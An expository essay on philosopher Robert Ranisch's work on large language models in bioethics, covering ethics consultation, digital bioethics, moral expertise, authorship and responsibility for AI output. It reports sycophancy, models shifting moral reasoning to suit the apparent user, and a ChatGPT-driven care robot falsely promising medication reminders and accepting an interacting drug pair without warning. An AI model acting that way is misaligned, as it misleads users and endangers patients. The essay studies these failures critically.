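# Robert Ranisch on large language models as tools in bioethical reasoning

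## Who Robert Ranisch is and what bioethical reasoning involves

Robert Ranisch is a philosopher and medical ethicist at the University of Potsdam in Germany. His field is bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine, health care and the life sciences. He works on digital technology in medicine, including chatbots, symptom-checker apps and care robots. Since the release of ChatGPT in 2022, he has written repeatedly about large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Bioethicists do much of their own work in text, so the systems Ranisch studies in the clinic might also help with their reasoning, or take it over. He does not appear to have published any paper devoted to ethicists' own use of LLMs, so much of his position on it has to be inferred from his work on doctors, patients and ethics committees.

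### Career and publications

Ranisch studied philosophy at Warwick, Jena and Oxford and took his doctorate in biomedical ethics in Düsseldorf and Tübingen, according to Brandenburg University of Technology's *Potsdam medical ethicist Robert Ranisch appointed to specialised ethics committee*. He has been junior professor of medical ethics with a focus on digitalisation in Potsdam since 2021. Germany's health ministry appointed him to a federal committee that began work in July 2025 and reviews ethically difficult drug trials, such as first tests in humans. When he took up the Potsdam post, he argued in the University of Potsdam's *Science needs values* (2021) that debate about new technologies should focus less on whether something is permissible and more on the question "How can we do this well?"

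His earlier work in Tübingen was practical. Ranisch, Riedel and colleagues (2021), in *Das Tübinger Modell der „Ethikbeauftragten der Station“*, describe a pilot project to place an ethics officer on every ward of the university hospital. The hospital already offered clinical ethics consultation, in which trained ethicists or a committee advise staff, patients or families facing a moral conflict in care. But the service received only about 30 requests a year in a hospital with 1,585 beds. Most came from doctors, while nurses were reluctant to ask. Requests tended to come from the same wards, often as a last resort, when the conflict was already acute and complex.

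Under the new model, experienced nurses volunteer for a two-day basic course and some further training, then serve as ethics officers, their ward's contacts for moral questions. A conflict goes through up to four steps, adapted from an existing scheme called METAP. The people concerned first try to reach a decision with the ethics officer. If that fails, they get advice from the officers' trainers, and after that the treatment team holds a short case discussion. The last step is a full consultation by the hospital's ethics committee. Fourteen officers took the basic course in 2020, against a target of 60 to 80. Ranisch and his co-authors reported high motivation, but also too little time, obstacles in the hospital hierarchy, and a training of about four days that could teach only the basics. They had no results yet on whether the model reduced nurses' moral distress.

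Ranisch and colleagues take up a complaint by two critics of hospital ethics, Meinolfus Strätling and Beate Sedemund-Adib, that hospitals hand moral problems to outside "experts" when they should be building moral competence among their own staff. The Tübingen model therefore leaves the first attempts at an answer to the staff caring for the patient. The paper predates ChatGPT and is not about AI, but a hospital that installed a chatbot for moral advice would face the same choice.

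Ranisch's publications on LLMs begin in 2023. Several are listed in *Newsletter Nr. 03* (2025), from a working group of Germany's Academy for Ethics in Medicine (AEM). That first year, Bushuven and others, with Ranisch as last author, tested ChatGPT's advice to bystanders in medical emergencies. In 2024 he and his Potsdam colleague Joschka Haltaufderheide published a systematic review of the ethics of ChatGPT in medicine. They also reported, in *Rapid Integration of LLMs in Healthcare Raises Ethical Concerns*, that a care robot running on ChatGPT promised medication reminders it could not give. The same year Ranisch published *Scapegoat-in-the-Loop?*, a short commentary on human control over medical AI. With Starke, Balke and nine others, he then wrote *Digital bioethics* (2026), on the use of data science and AI methods in bioethical research. Only the commentary is his alone, and the other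 papers show positions he shares with his co-authors. He also gives his own views in a University of Potsdam interview, *My Doctor, the Chatbot* (2026), where he says he wants chatbots to complement doctors, not replace them. He was speaking of medicine and does not extend the point to ethicists there.

### What a bioethicist does

Suppose an 84-year-old woman with advanced dementia has stopped eating. Her son asks for a feeding tube, but the nurses believe she is refusing food and want to respect that.

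An ethicist starts with the facts: whether the woman can still swallow, what a tube would do for her, and whether she ever wrote down her wishes. The ethicist then describes the case, and the wording matters because "has stopped eating" and "is refusing food" already suggest different answers. The next step is to name the values in conflict, which are the woman's wishes, her comfort and the length of her life. The reasoning itself consists of applying principles or comparing cases to build an argument. It ends in a normative judgement, a conclusion about what ought to be done, which the ethicist then has to defend against people who disagree.

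The best-known approach to bioethical reasoning is principlism, which Tom Beauchamp and James Childress developed. An ethicist using it weighs four principles: respect for autonomy (the patient's own choices), beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (not doing harm) and justice. These principles are "mid-level" in the sense that people with very different moral theories can accept them. They have no fixed ranking. In the feeding-tube case, autonomy may be a reason against the tube and beneficence a reason for it, and someone has to weigh the two because the principles do not settle which should prevail.

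In casuistry, the ethicist instead starts from a clear case on which most people agree and asks how far the hard case resembles it. In reflective equilibrium, a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls, the ethicist revises general principles and judgements about particular cases in light of each other until they fit together.

Bioethical reasoning in a hospital or nursing home is rarely done alone. *Experiences with remote ethics consultation* (Braun, Funer and colleagues, 2026), with Ranisch as fourth of five authors, describes the usual course of a consultation: gather the facts, hear everyone involved, identify the possible courses of action, and recommend one on the basis of joint reasoning. The recommendation is not binding, and responsibility stays with the treatment team. Ranisch's chair houses such a service, Ethikberatung Brandenburg, which advises nursing homes, general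 practitioners and small hospitals remotely.

Braun and colleagues held three focus groups with 14 certified consultants in October 2024 to inform that service. Most preferred to meet in person, because on video they missed signs that someone was nervous or angry, and they lost the chat in the corridor afterwards. Others liked the calmer, more structured talk on video and thought it protected people from domineering senior staff. To interpret this split, Braun and colleagues draw on a distinction between two ideas of the consultant's job. The "analytical" consultant solves problems by clarifying concepts and working towards a well-founded decision, while the "hermeneutic" consultant helps people to understand one another and to put their own moral views into words. They hypothesise that analytical consultants will mind video meetings less. The sample is small and the study did not cover chatbots,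 but the distinction is relevant to them too. An LLM that reads a written case summary picks up even fewer of the cues present in the room than a consultant on video does, and that loss matters more if the job is hermeneutic.

### The methods ethicists report

*Non-empirical methods for ethics research on digital technologies in medicine, health care* (Ursin, Müller and colleagues, 2024), with Ranisch as last author, examines how closely published papers follow such methods. "Non-empirical" here refers to argumentative and conceptual work in ethics, as opposed to surveys and interviews. The study covered the 2019 to 2022 volumes of the ten medical ethics journals with the highest impact factors. Of 4,831 records, 2,155 were original work of the right type, 122 of those dealt with digital technology in health, and 82 remained after a full reading.

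| What the article did | Articles (of 82) |
|---|---|
| Referred to an ethical approach, framework, concept or theory | 52 |
| Combined argument with empirical methods | 23 |
| Named its non-empirical method with a specific term | 17 |
| Gave a reason for choosing the method | 9 |
| Referred to Beauchamp and Childress's principlism | 6 |
| Cited a source that describes the method | 4 |
| Used reflective equilibrium | 1 |
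| Used casuistry | 0 |

Ursin and six colleagues had expected far more variety. Among the articles that named a method, the most common label was "ethical analysis", which four used. For the articles that named none, the team had to reconstruct the procedure from verbs such as "arguing", "discussing" and "exploring". Handbooks were little help, because they often use "method", "approach" and "theory" interchangeably.

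These counts measure what authors report, which may differ from what they do. A philosopher can use reflective equilibrium without naming it, and Ursin and colleagues say the problem may be poor description rather than a lack of methods. They also leave open whether the pattern holds outside digital health. AI was the most frequent topic, with 29 articles. But the sample stops at the end of 2022, just as ChatGPT appeared, so it shows the field before LLMs became a common tool.

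Even with those limits, the finding matters for whether a machine could do this work. A field that seldom writes down its procedure has no agreed method to give an LLM and no agreed test of whether the LLM has followed one. Ursin and colleagues do not draw that conclusion, but they describe a related dispute. On one view, ethicists should explain how they arrived at an argument so that others can retrace it. On another, moral argument is by nature creative and somewhat opaque, and describing the failed attempts adds nothing to the validity of the final version. On the first view, ethicists would also need to explain any part an LLM played. If the second is right, it should matter less whether a person or a program first thought of an argument, since readers can judge the finished text on its merits.

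### How a language model produces an answer

An LLM generates answers from the context and the preceding words rather than looking them up, as Michael Färber, one of the experts interviewed in *Why we humanize chatbots*, explains. The model takes in the text so far as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the string, and repeats until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from training on a vast body of text. Developers then usually train the model further on human approval. People compare answers, and the training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Since people tend to like being agreed with, this can reward flattery along with helpfulness. Researchers call the result sycophancy, which Ranisch and Haltaufderheide describe as telling users what they want to hear, whether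 or not it is accurate. In the University of Potsdam interview, Ranisch says more bluntly that the models have "no sense of truth" and can become echo chambers. That is a simplification, as he himself signals. Developers also train models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, which pushes the models towards accuracy. But this correction is weakest in ethics, because contested moral questions have no agreed answers to check against.

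### Three roles for a model

An ethicist could use such a system to supply material, to criticise an argument, or to deliver the judgement itself.

Supplying material is the most modest of these. Bioethics Today's *Reimagining Bioethics in the Era of AI Agents* mentions using AI agents, systems that carry out tasks of several steps, to review and synthesise literature. A model might also list the values at stake in a case. Checking the sources can catch mistakes, but a consideration missing from the list is harder to notice. Help with wording is even more modest. Ranisch and Haltaufderheide disclose that they used ChatGPT for grammar and paraphrasing in their robot paper and checked that it had not influenced the content. This is a small piece of direct evidence that Ranisch himself accepts an LLM's help with wording but not with content. Earp (2025), in *Doing ethics with AI*, considers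 an LLM that does contribute content, as something like the "junior author" of a bioethics paper. He notes that most medical and bioethics publishers allow LLMs to polish text but refuse them authorship, partly because they cannot take responsibility for what they produce.

As a critic, a model would look for gaps in a person's existing reasoning. Bioethics Today describes how clinical ethicists might ask a system for a second opinion on a hard case, and cites as an example a framework by Dutta Roy that applies several ethical theories to the same case. An objection can be good whatever its source, and a trained ethicist can judge it. The obvious danger is sycophancy, because a model that tends to agree gives false reassurance and may be least likely to raise objections with the ethicists who most need them.

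A system that delivers the judgement does the weighing itself, and some programs already attempt this. In *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas*, Meier compares ChatGPT with METHAD, an algorithm he helped to build on fuzzy cognitive maps, which are networks of concepts joined by weighted links. Both apply Beauchamp and Childress's principles to medical dilemmas. They differ in how well a user can see why they reached an answer and in the kinds of mistakes they make, and Meier thinks an ideal advisory program would combine the two. An advisory program can recommend a course of action and leave the decision to the treatment team, as human consultants in Germany do. But Bioethics Today also suggests that AI could support health workers who have no ethics training, in places without a consultation service. These workers would have the most to gain from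 a recommendation, but they would also be the least able to tell whether it was sound or just well worded.

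## Methodological papers: AI among the ethicist's methods

*Digital bioethics*, published in *Medicine, Health Care and Philosophy* in April 2026, is the closest Ranisch comes to addressing how ethicists should use LLMs. He is the ninth of twelve authors. Starke and colleagues describe the paper as the result of a consensus process among scholars from bioethics, philosophy, data science and the digital humanities, so its claims belong to the group. Nothing in the paper shows which passages he wrote.

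### The "digital turn"

The idea of adding digital methods to bioethics is older than ChatGPT. In *Digital bioethics: introducing new methods for the study of bioethical issues*, Schneider, Vayena and Blasimme (2021) used the term "digital turn" for the use of computational social science to trace how people argue about bioethical issues online. Salloch and Ursin (2023) widened the idea in *The birth of the "digital turn" in bioethics?*, which went online in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released. Their title alludes to the "empirical turn" of some two decades earlier, when bioethicists took up surveys and interviews. They distinguish "empirical digital bioethics", which replaces or complements such social research, from "argumentative digital bioethics", which applies data science to normative questions themselves. Using an LLM to weigh a patient's case belongs to the argumentative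 kind.

Sabine Salloch then won funding from the German Research Foundation (DFG) for a network of researchers in German-speaking countries. The network's plans included four meetings, a digital journal club, a special issue and a joint grant application, according to DFG's *Digital Bioethics Network*. Hannover Medical School coordinated the network, which ran from October 2023 to September 2026 and had partners in Munich, Leipzig and Braunschweig, according to ZB MED's *Digital Bioethics Network*. The 2026 paper probably grew out of the network, since Salloch is its last author and several co-authors work at the partner institutions.

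Some critics see the supposed new turn as only a revival of old debates about empirical bioethics. Starke and colleagues partly agree, since a program that helps code interviews continues an existing method. But they think other tools change what ethicists can know and how they come to know it. Some data sets are too large for anyone to read in full, and some programs simulate moral reasoning.

### A field defined by its method

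"Digital bioethics" could mean the ethics of digital technology or ethics done with digital technology. In a forthcoming handbook chapter, Ranisch, Vayena and Buchholz call these ethics *of* and ethics *with* digital technologies. Starke and colleagues use "digital bioethics" only for ethics done with digital technology, and call the ethics of digital technology "bioethics of the digital". Any study then fits in a grid of methods and topics, filled here with simple examples.

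| | Non-digital topic | Digital topic |
|---|---|---|
| **Digital method** | An algorithm that models decisions about life support | A machine analysis of how social media users discuss health apps |
| **Conventional method** | A philosophical argument about tube feeding | A philosophical argument about AI diagnoses that nobody can explain |

The top row is digital bioethics and the right-hand column is bioethics of the digital. Starke and colleagues prefer to define the field by method because medicine is becoming digital throughout, and a label for "digital topics" would eventually cover almost everything. They also draw on Hofmann's *Bioethics: No Method—No Discipline?*, which doubts that bioethics is a discipline because it lacks well-established methodological rules. They reply that if shared methods make a field, digital bioethics has a good claim to be one.

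The reply is weaker than it looks, because scraping social media and asking an LLM to weigh a case have little in common except that both use computers. The group itself calls the field an umbrella for "extremely different activities". The definition also doesn't provide the explicit procedure that Ursin and colleagues found missing from most ethics papers.

Two other parts of the definition matter more for LLMs. First, the work must have a "normative background", meaning ethical theories, concepts or arguments for evaluating the question, so data analysis alone does not qualify. Second, the definition covers all kinds of bioethical questions, whereas Salloch and Ursin referred to research questions. It therefore includes a hospital ethicist consulting a model about a patient.

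The group's examples show that the field is already varied. One team used machine learning to study social media debate about the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Another trained models on Dutch committee reports about assisted dying, to classify the cases and generate fictional ones. Several groups are developing programs to predict what an incapacitated patient would have wanted, and another team fine-tuned an LLM (trained it further on selected texts) to write ethical analyses. Starke and colleagues say that digital methods merely "facilitate" some of this work, such as writing, but that a machine-learning predictor of patients' preferences would be impossible without them.

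Robert Ranisch treats an LLM as more than a writing aid once it structures, simulates or informs ethical reasoning. The moral assumptions built into the model then enter the work, and the ethicist has to examine them. The established methods of empirical bioethics are of limited help here because researchers designed them to study human attitudes.

### Lessons from four other fields

Starke and colleagues look at four fields that adopted digital methods earlier. Scholars in the digital humanities argued for years over who belonged to the field, and some proposed a "big tent" open to everyone. Starke and colleagues take from this debate the need to separate three activities: studying digital culture, working with digitised sources, and answering questions by computation.

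Experimental philosophical bioethics tests how people's moral judgements change when researchers alter details of a vignette, a short written case. Critics object that a few lines of text lack the pressure of a real situation, and people have made different choices in virtual reality than on paper. Starke and colleagues conclude that digital tools can make such research more realistic. They do not discuss what this difference in choices implies for LLMs, but it is a reason for caution, because a model that receives a typed case summary is also working from a vignette.

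Their third comparison is with computational medicine, especially psychiatry. Some psychiatrists hoped that large data sets would settle what mental disorders really are. The group doubts this, and does not expect data to settle ethical questions either. It says computational findings are likely to "inform and guide, not replace ethical deliberation". This is the paper's plainest statement against replacement, and Ranisch shares responsibility for it as a co-author.

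In biology, the fourth field, computers met with scepticism in the 1960s, including a fear that they would replace researchers. Biologists first used them to compile data, as in a 1965 atlas of protein sequences. Managing the data then changed the research and gave rise to bioinformatics. This history is encouraging, but ethicists cannot test a computed moral conclusion the way biologists could test a computer's prediction in the laboratory.

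### Pitfalls and recommendations

The first pitfall concerns data from the internet. Social media companies design their platforms to provoke reactions, so many angry posts about a treatment may reflect the ranking algorithm as much as public opinion. Automation may also lead researchers to trust an output because a machine produced it (automation bias) and to lose skills they no longer practise, including writing. Some people may fear a "de-humanisation" of ethics, which could weaken accountability and public trust.

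Starke and colleagues also worry that some ethical theories may be easier to compute than others, and that ethicists who rely on digital methods could drift towards those theories without deciding to. Finally, some digital projects so far have had little connection to normative argument. A survey of a million posts does not show what anyone ought to do, so researchers need to plan from the outset how their data will bear on an argument. The group thinks LLMs might help with peripheral parts of this task, by working out what data a normative question requires or by spotting factual claims that lack evidence, but that people should, for now, still do most of the work of connecting the facts to the moral argument.

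The recommendations follow from these worries and from the needs of a young field:

- Ethicists need hardware, software and data that are as openly available as possible.
- Universities should train them in data analysis, machine learning and computational modelling alongside ethics. The group knows of no programme that does this for bioethicists.
- Researchers should reflect on what their data add to a normative argument and which moral assumptions their tools bring in. Workshops and further research on combining the two would help.
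- Where analysis is highly automated, the methods should be explainable and the results easy to inspect visually.
- The field needs standards of practice, with separate ones for online data analysis, AI-supported writing and clinical ethics support, as well as reporting guidelines for data-driven studies.
- Ethics institutes should form alliances with computer science and engineering departments, and the field needs places to publish, funding and recognition from professional societies.

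Most of this advice is for universities, funders and journals. Ethicists who use a chatbot to write a paper will find good warnings in it, but no rules about which steps to do themselves or what to disclose. The group leaves those rules to the standards it calls for.

### Can a model be a moral expert?

Ferrario and Biller-Andorno (2024), in *Curb your enthusiasm*, argue against calling an LLM an expert. They are responding to *Exploring the potential utility of AI large language models for medical ethics*, in which Balas, Wadden and colleagues had a panel of experts evaluate GPT-4's answers to medical ethics cases. Ferrario and Biller-Andorno accept that a model can identify ethical issues and retrieve relevant information. But they argue that an expert understands the subject, whereas an LLM computes word probabilities, with an element of chance. They add that an expert strives to manage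 knowledge well, through traits such as conscientiousness, curiosity and humility, which an LLM lacks.

They therefore propose two narrower uses. A model could search health records and scientific literature for evidence that bears on a case. It could also help teach, for instance by writing fictional cases or giving answers for students to compare with those of medical ethicists. EMJ's *AI in Medical Ethics* reports a bolder view from researchers at Hiroshima University, who think LLMs could serve students as "second-best" advisers and moral exemplars where teaching resources are scarce.

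The best objection is that describing how a model generates text does not settle what it has learned. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that researchers can detect moral categories in a model's internal activity, and that people sometimes rate a model's advice at least as highly as a professional ethicist's. Someone facing a hard decision may care more about whether the advice is good than about whether the adviser is curious. But highly rated advice can still be wrong, and the same paper cites signs of instability, such as models that adapt their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the user. This instability gives Ferrario and Biller-Andorno a better argument than the one from word probabilities, because an adviser whose reasons change with the audience is unreliable whether or not it understands anything.

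The bioethicist Tod Chambers sets a different test in The Hastings Center's *What If AI Could Be a Bioethics Scholar?* (2026). He gave a model the case of a patient who refused a low-risk, high-benefit intervention. Within seconds it listed the conflicting principles and recommended respecting the refusal if the patient was capable of deciding. Chambers considers this the easier part of a scholar's job, which also requires producing something new and noticing that an accepted practice is wrong. He doubts that a model asked to oversee the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated, would have questioned the study itself.

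Nobody has run that test, and many human reviewers of the time would have failed it. But when one reader asked Anthropic's Claude about the essay, Claude tried to meet both of Chambers's demands. It argued that asking children for their "assent" is for show, because doctors override a child's refusal when the stakes are high. It then proposed giving children a graded right to make mistakes, and conceded that this resembled existing ideas in disability ethics and the philosophy of childhood. Claude showed some ability to find fault with an accepted practice, although the essay had set that challenge.

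### Models as co-writers

A model can draft a paper whether or not it is an expert. Earp asks whether an LLM could be the "junior author" of one, and answers in the Earp slides, "No, not right now". He and his co-authors are more permissive about whether the person using it can be an author. *Authorship Without Writing* (Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) compares two invented professors. Smith gives a postdoc a thesis, an outline and some key citations, criticises the draft, checks the revision and signs as senior author. Jones does exactly the same with an LLM.

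Hurshman and colleagues' first premise is that Smith is an author even though she wrote none of the words. She meets the four criteria of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors: she contributed to the conception, revised the draft critically, approved the final version and accepts accountability for it. The second premise is that if Smith is an author, so is Jones, because their contributions are the same. Jones is therefore an author. Anyone who rejects this conclusion would have to change the criteria, and many senior researchers would then lose their authorship too. Hurshman and colleagues say their claim is only about what counts as authorship, and that there may still be good reasons not to write this way.

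They consider several objections, including that Jones has no junior colleague to mentor and that an LLM cannot take responsibility for its share of the work. To the second they reply that Jones must then vouch for everything herself, which arguably makes her more of an author than Smith. A harder objection is that the senior-author convention comes from fields that divide their labour, which conceptual bioethics mostly does not do. They themselves cite figures showing that empirical papers in bioethics averaged 2.97 authors and conceptual papers 1.35. Philosophers often discover that a distinction fails only when they try to write it down, and Jones would miss such failures. Kato (2026), in *An author's approval has a history*, reports a related problem from experience, that AI sometimes improves the writing but makes the argument worse. If that is common, even the help with wording that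 Ranisch and Haltaufderheide allowed themselves needs the check on content that they carried out.

Journal editors have to decide what to do about such papers. Schuklenk has edited the journal *Bioethics* for 25 years and now sees authors who submit two or three full manuscripts a week. In *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship* (2026), he argues that editors cannot find out who wrote a text, since detection software is unreliable, and that reviewers judge the work without knowing its author anyway. He thinks a journal needs only a named person who guarantees the claims and sources and faces consequences if they are false. Ryan instead proposes a new type of article in *The author as reporter of research advancing AI output* (2026), in which scholars would report what a model found and submit their prompts and checks.

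Schuklenk's guarantor works well against invented references, because anyone can check whether a source exists. It is less useful against poor moral arguments, for which nobody faces sanctions. Ryan's records would help more with those, at least for readers who think an ethicist should be able to retrace how an argument came about.

### Agents and second opinions

In their Bioethics Today editorial, Austin Stroud and Richard Sharp discuss uses of AI beyond writing. They expect AI agents to review literature, find the laws and hospital policies relevant to a case, draft notes of family meetings, and perhaps interview research participants or simulate a focus group. They also propose getting a second opinion from a system with several ethical frameworks, which is harder to get right. They argue for preparing now partly because health systems want to save money and will press ethicists to use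 such tools.

*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an older program that learned from a medical ethicist who scored possible responses to cases against four duties and marked the right one. The program could not learn from two trainers who disagreed, so it could only predict what its own trainer would say. An LLM learns from many writers, and a system with several frameworks avoids dependence on one ethicist. But when the frameworks recommend different things, someone still has to choose between them, and ethicists disagree about how. As a second opinion, such a system is more useful for the considerations it raises than for its verdict, and it is hardly independent if the ethicist used the same model to form the first opinion.

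### An invented example

None of these papers works through a case, so here is an invented one. An ethicist is writing about whether doctors should offer deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes in the brain, to adults with severe anorexia. The treatment is experimental, and critics say the illness may distort the judgement of patients who consent to it.

An LLM can search for trials and summarise them. The ethicist opens every source it cites and runs a separate database search, because the summary won't show whether a study is missing. The model can also sort 5,000 posts from patient forums into themes. The group's warnings about online data apply here, so the ethicist codes a random 200 posts by hand to compare, asks which posts the platform promotes, and remembers that the sickest patients may not post at all.

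Even if 70 per cent of the posts favour access to the treatment, that does not show that doctors should offer it. The ethicist has to supply and defend a moral premise that connects the two, for example that patients' hopes count for more when other treatments have failed. Starke and colleagues leave this step mostly to people. The model can still help with other steps. It might flag that the draft cites no evidence for its assumption that most such patients cannot validly consent. If the model frames every objection in terms of the four principles, the ethicist should ask what another approach, such as feminist bioethics, would add.

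The model may then polish the text. The ethicist discloses this and compares the new version with the old line by line, because polishing can easily change "some patients may lack capacity" to "patients lack capacity", which reads better but makes a different claim.

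## Philosophical arguments: delegated judgement, responsibility and human-like language

Ethicists who check a polished draft line by line can fairly take responsibility for it. This is often harder for doctors who approve an AI system's output, because they cannot always see how the system reached it. Ranisch's commentary *Scapegoat-in-the-Loop?* (2024) discusses the blame these doctors can face, so any lesson for ethicists is an inference.

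### Doctors and patients as co-reasoners

Ranisch was replying to *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* (Salloch and Eriksen, 2024), an article on machine-learning programs that help doctors with decisions such as diagnosis. People debating these programs often call for a "human in the loop", a person who reviews or approves the program's proposals, but leave unclear what that person should do. Inspired by the philosopher Onora O'Neill, Salloch and Eriksen suggest that patients should be "fellow workers" who help to interpret the output. For example, if a program advises against an operation because it estimates a high risk of complications, the doctor may know what kind of patients the program was trained on, while the patient knows which complications she could live with. According to the summary in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), both should judge whether, how and why to use the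 technology.

Salloch and Eriksen also object to weighing ethical principles against each other, as principlism does. They prefer to integrate them, which for O'Neill means looking for an action that satisfies several demands at once. In the feeding-tube case, the nurses could offer the woman food by hand and stop whenever she turns away. That respects her apparent refusal and still gives her the chance to eat. Some conflicts leave no such option, but finding one where it exists depends on knowing what the people involved could accept. A model that only scores the principles would miss that option.

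PhilArchive lists 17 commentaries on the article in one issue of the *American Journal of Bioethics*. Søren Holm and Thomas Ploug raise the problem of unequal knowledge, starting with the example of a car mechanic who knows more about the engine than the car's owner. Patients may be in a similar position when they face both a doctor and a machine.

### How a reviewer becomes a scapegoat

In his two-page commentary, Ranisch calls the article an "insightful contribution". The commentary's subtitle refers to the "(mis)attribution of responsibility". He repeats the worry about scapegoats in later work with his Potsdam colleague Piotr Wiliński. The argument reconstructed below concludes with Ranisch's worry, but its premises are inferred from the wider debate.

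1. A human in the loop should secure two things: someone who can catch the system's mistakes, and someone who can answer for the result.
2. It is fair to blame people for a result only if they had enough knowledge and influence to prevent it.
3. Doctors who approve an AI system's output often lack that knowledge or influence, because the system is opaque or the hospital gives them too little time to check.
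4. Their approval still makes them the obvious people to blame.
5. Human control over medical AI can therefore turn doctors into scapegoats for mistakes they could not have prevented.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* points out that this can also keep a faulty system in use, since the blame goes elsewhere. In *Percentages and reasons*, Herrmann, Wabro and Winkler (2024) observe that the doctor is both the person who should receive an explanation of the AI's output and the person who bears ultimate responsibility.

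The third premise is true of only some systems. In the interviews behind *Responsibly trusting artificial intelligence in medical imaging diagnostics*, radiologists and pathologists trusted AI results only if they could check them. When a program marks a suspected tumour, the radiologist can look at the scan, and it may be fair to blame one who doesn't. A doctor who is told only that a patient has a 70 per cent risk of sepsis has nothing comparable to look at.

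Salloch and Eriksen responded to their commentators in December 2024, but their original article already suggests a reply. They too reject a reviewer who merely signs off on the output. A doctor who has questioned the output with the patient knows more about it, and *Promoting Responsible Use of AI in African Healthcare* reports that Salloch and Eriksen demand rules that let people overrule the machine. Such a doctor comes closer to meeting the second premise. However, long conversations use up the time that hospitals hope to save with AI, and patients who helped interpret the output might share the blame.

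### Taking responsibility voluntarily

In *Meaningful Responsibilisation*, a 2026 conference abstract, Wiliński and Ranisch start from the opposite danger, that nobody is responsible at all. A "responsibility gap" arises when autonomous technology causes a bad outcome and it would be unfair to hold the medical staff responsible. Some philosophers think AI in healthcare is permissible only if people can close such gaps. One proposal is "responsibilisation", in which doctors voluntarily take responsibility for what the AI caused. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby defend a shared version of it in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (2023).

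Wiliński and Ranisch argue that doctors may not be responsible for such outcomes in the traditional sense, but can "and perhaps should" take responsibility by extending the obligations they already have to their patients. Parents do something similar when they pay for a window their child broke, since their role gives them a reason to answer for the damage.

Wiliński and Ranisch set two conditions for this to be meaningful. The first is expertise, which puts doctors in a position to fulfil their duties. The second is a professional role, with legal and moral standards that define those duties and their limits for each specialty. They warn that without reasonable conditions, staff could become scapegoats or responsibility could fall on people more or less at random. Giubilini, in *It is not about AI, it is about humans*, similarly suggests that talk of responsibility gaps reveals obligations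 that health professionals have independently of AI.

The conditions make the choice of who takes responsibility less arbitrary, but they may not prevent scapegoating. If doctors should volunteer, a refusal looks like a breach of duty, and the hospital or the developer can rely on them to accept responsibility. The conditions apply to the doctor and do not settle what the company that built the system owes. Sharing responsibility, as Lang and colleagues propose, would protect doctors better.

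### From doctors to ethicists

Neither argument is about ethicists, who have an advantage over doctors because they can test a moral argument on the page without knowing how the model produced it. This weakens the third premise of the scapegoat argument, unless the ethicist has no time to do the testing. Suppose a hospital group buys a model that drafts ethics recommendations and asks one consultant to approve twenty a day. The consultant will miss things, especially considerations that the drafts leave out. The treatment team, which remains responsible for the decision, can then point to the consultant's approval, and the consultant can point to the model.

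Wiliński and Ranisch's conditions also fit ethicists less well than doctors. Doctors have licences, specialties and a large body of law about their duties. Ethics consultants may have certificates, but philosophers disagree about what moral expertise is, and there is much less law about what a consultant owes a patient. An ethicist can still volunteer to answer for a model's advice, but it is harder to say what that commits the ethicist to.

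People may also use the machine itself as a scapegoat. *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* describes an experiment in which participants divided $10 between themselves and another person. They could involve ChatGPT in the decision, although this made the experiment much longer. About 35 per cent did so, and they gave significantly less than the others. Less generous people may have been more likely to choose ChatGPT, so this difference alone does not show that involving it made anyone less generous. But their willingness to accept the delay suggests that some participants saw an advantage in involving ChatGPT, and an ethics committee that dreads telling a family to stop treatment might see one too.

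### When delegation becomes abdication

In *What does “delegation” mean in LLM use*, the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff (2026) asks what users of an LLM must keep for themselves. He classifies uses by how much judgement the user hands over and how much control the user keeps over the knowledge the model draws on. He studies prompts as "delegation artifacts" because they show how users divide the work between themselves and the system. His two case studies are automated grading and the termination of contracts in public administration. In both, the interface and the institutional setting can hide how much judgement people have handed over.

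Mühlhoff concludes that an LLM must remain a tool. Users need to control the underlying knowledge, judge independently, and be able to justify their decisions and take responsibility for them. Otherwise, delegation risks becoming "moral abdication".

Some invented prompts show how this would work in bioethics. An ethicist who uploads ten guidelines and asks which of them mention tube feeding delegates little judgement and has chosen the sources. An ethicist who asks a general chatbot "Should we place the tube?" delegates almost all the judgement and does not know what the answer draws on. "Summarise the morally relevant facts in this record" delegates more judgement than it seems to, because the source is fixed and the task looks clerical, but deciding which facts are morally relevant is a large part of an ethicist's job.

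Mühlhoff is stricter than Wiliński and Ranisch about consultants who willingly take full responsibility for a recommendation they could not defend. By his standard, these consultants have still abdicated. Wiliński and Ranisch's first condition requires expertise, which a consultant can have without using it on the case at hand.

However, his demand for control over the knowledge base seems too strict for some uses. Users of general-purpose LLMs don't control what the models learned in training, so the demand, taken literally, would rule out even asking one for objections. Control over sources matters more for facts than for arguments. It is also unclear how often people let LLMs deliberate for them. *The social consequences of AI delegation* reports that growing numbers of people consult LLMs on health, law and personal questions, but calls the evidence for actual delegation uneven.

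### The robot's false promises

Users may find it easier to keep their own judgement if they see the model as a tool, and human-like language makes it harder to see it that way. In August 2024, Ranisch and Haltaufderheide asked several versions of ChatGPT for medication reminders, which the models could not provide. The models declined when asked in English but agreed when asked in German.

Ranisch and Haltaufderheide then tested a commercial care app that connected ChatGPT to Pepper, a humanoid robot about 1.2 metres tall. The robot confirmed a reminder in all 154 completed runs of a direct request, in all 28 completed runs of a scripted conversation, and in 28 of 36 completed runs of free conversation. In each of those 28 free conversations, it also agreed to remind the user to take ibuprofen together with the diuretic torasemide, without warning that the two drugs interact.

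In the 154 direct requests, the testers cleared the robot's interface only after each of five versions of the question, so one false promise could have made the next more likely. The results from the other two scenarios are more convincing because the testers cleared the interface after every run. A few days after the first tests, Ranisch and Haltaufderheide could no longer reproduce the fault in the paid version of ChatGPT.

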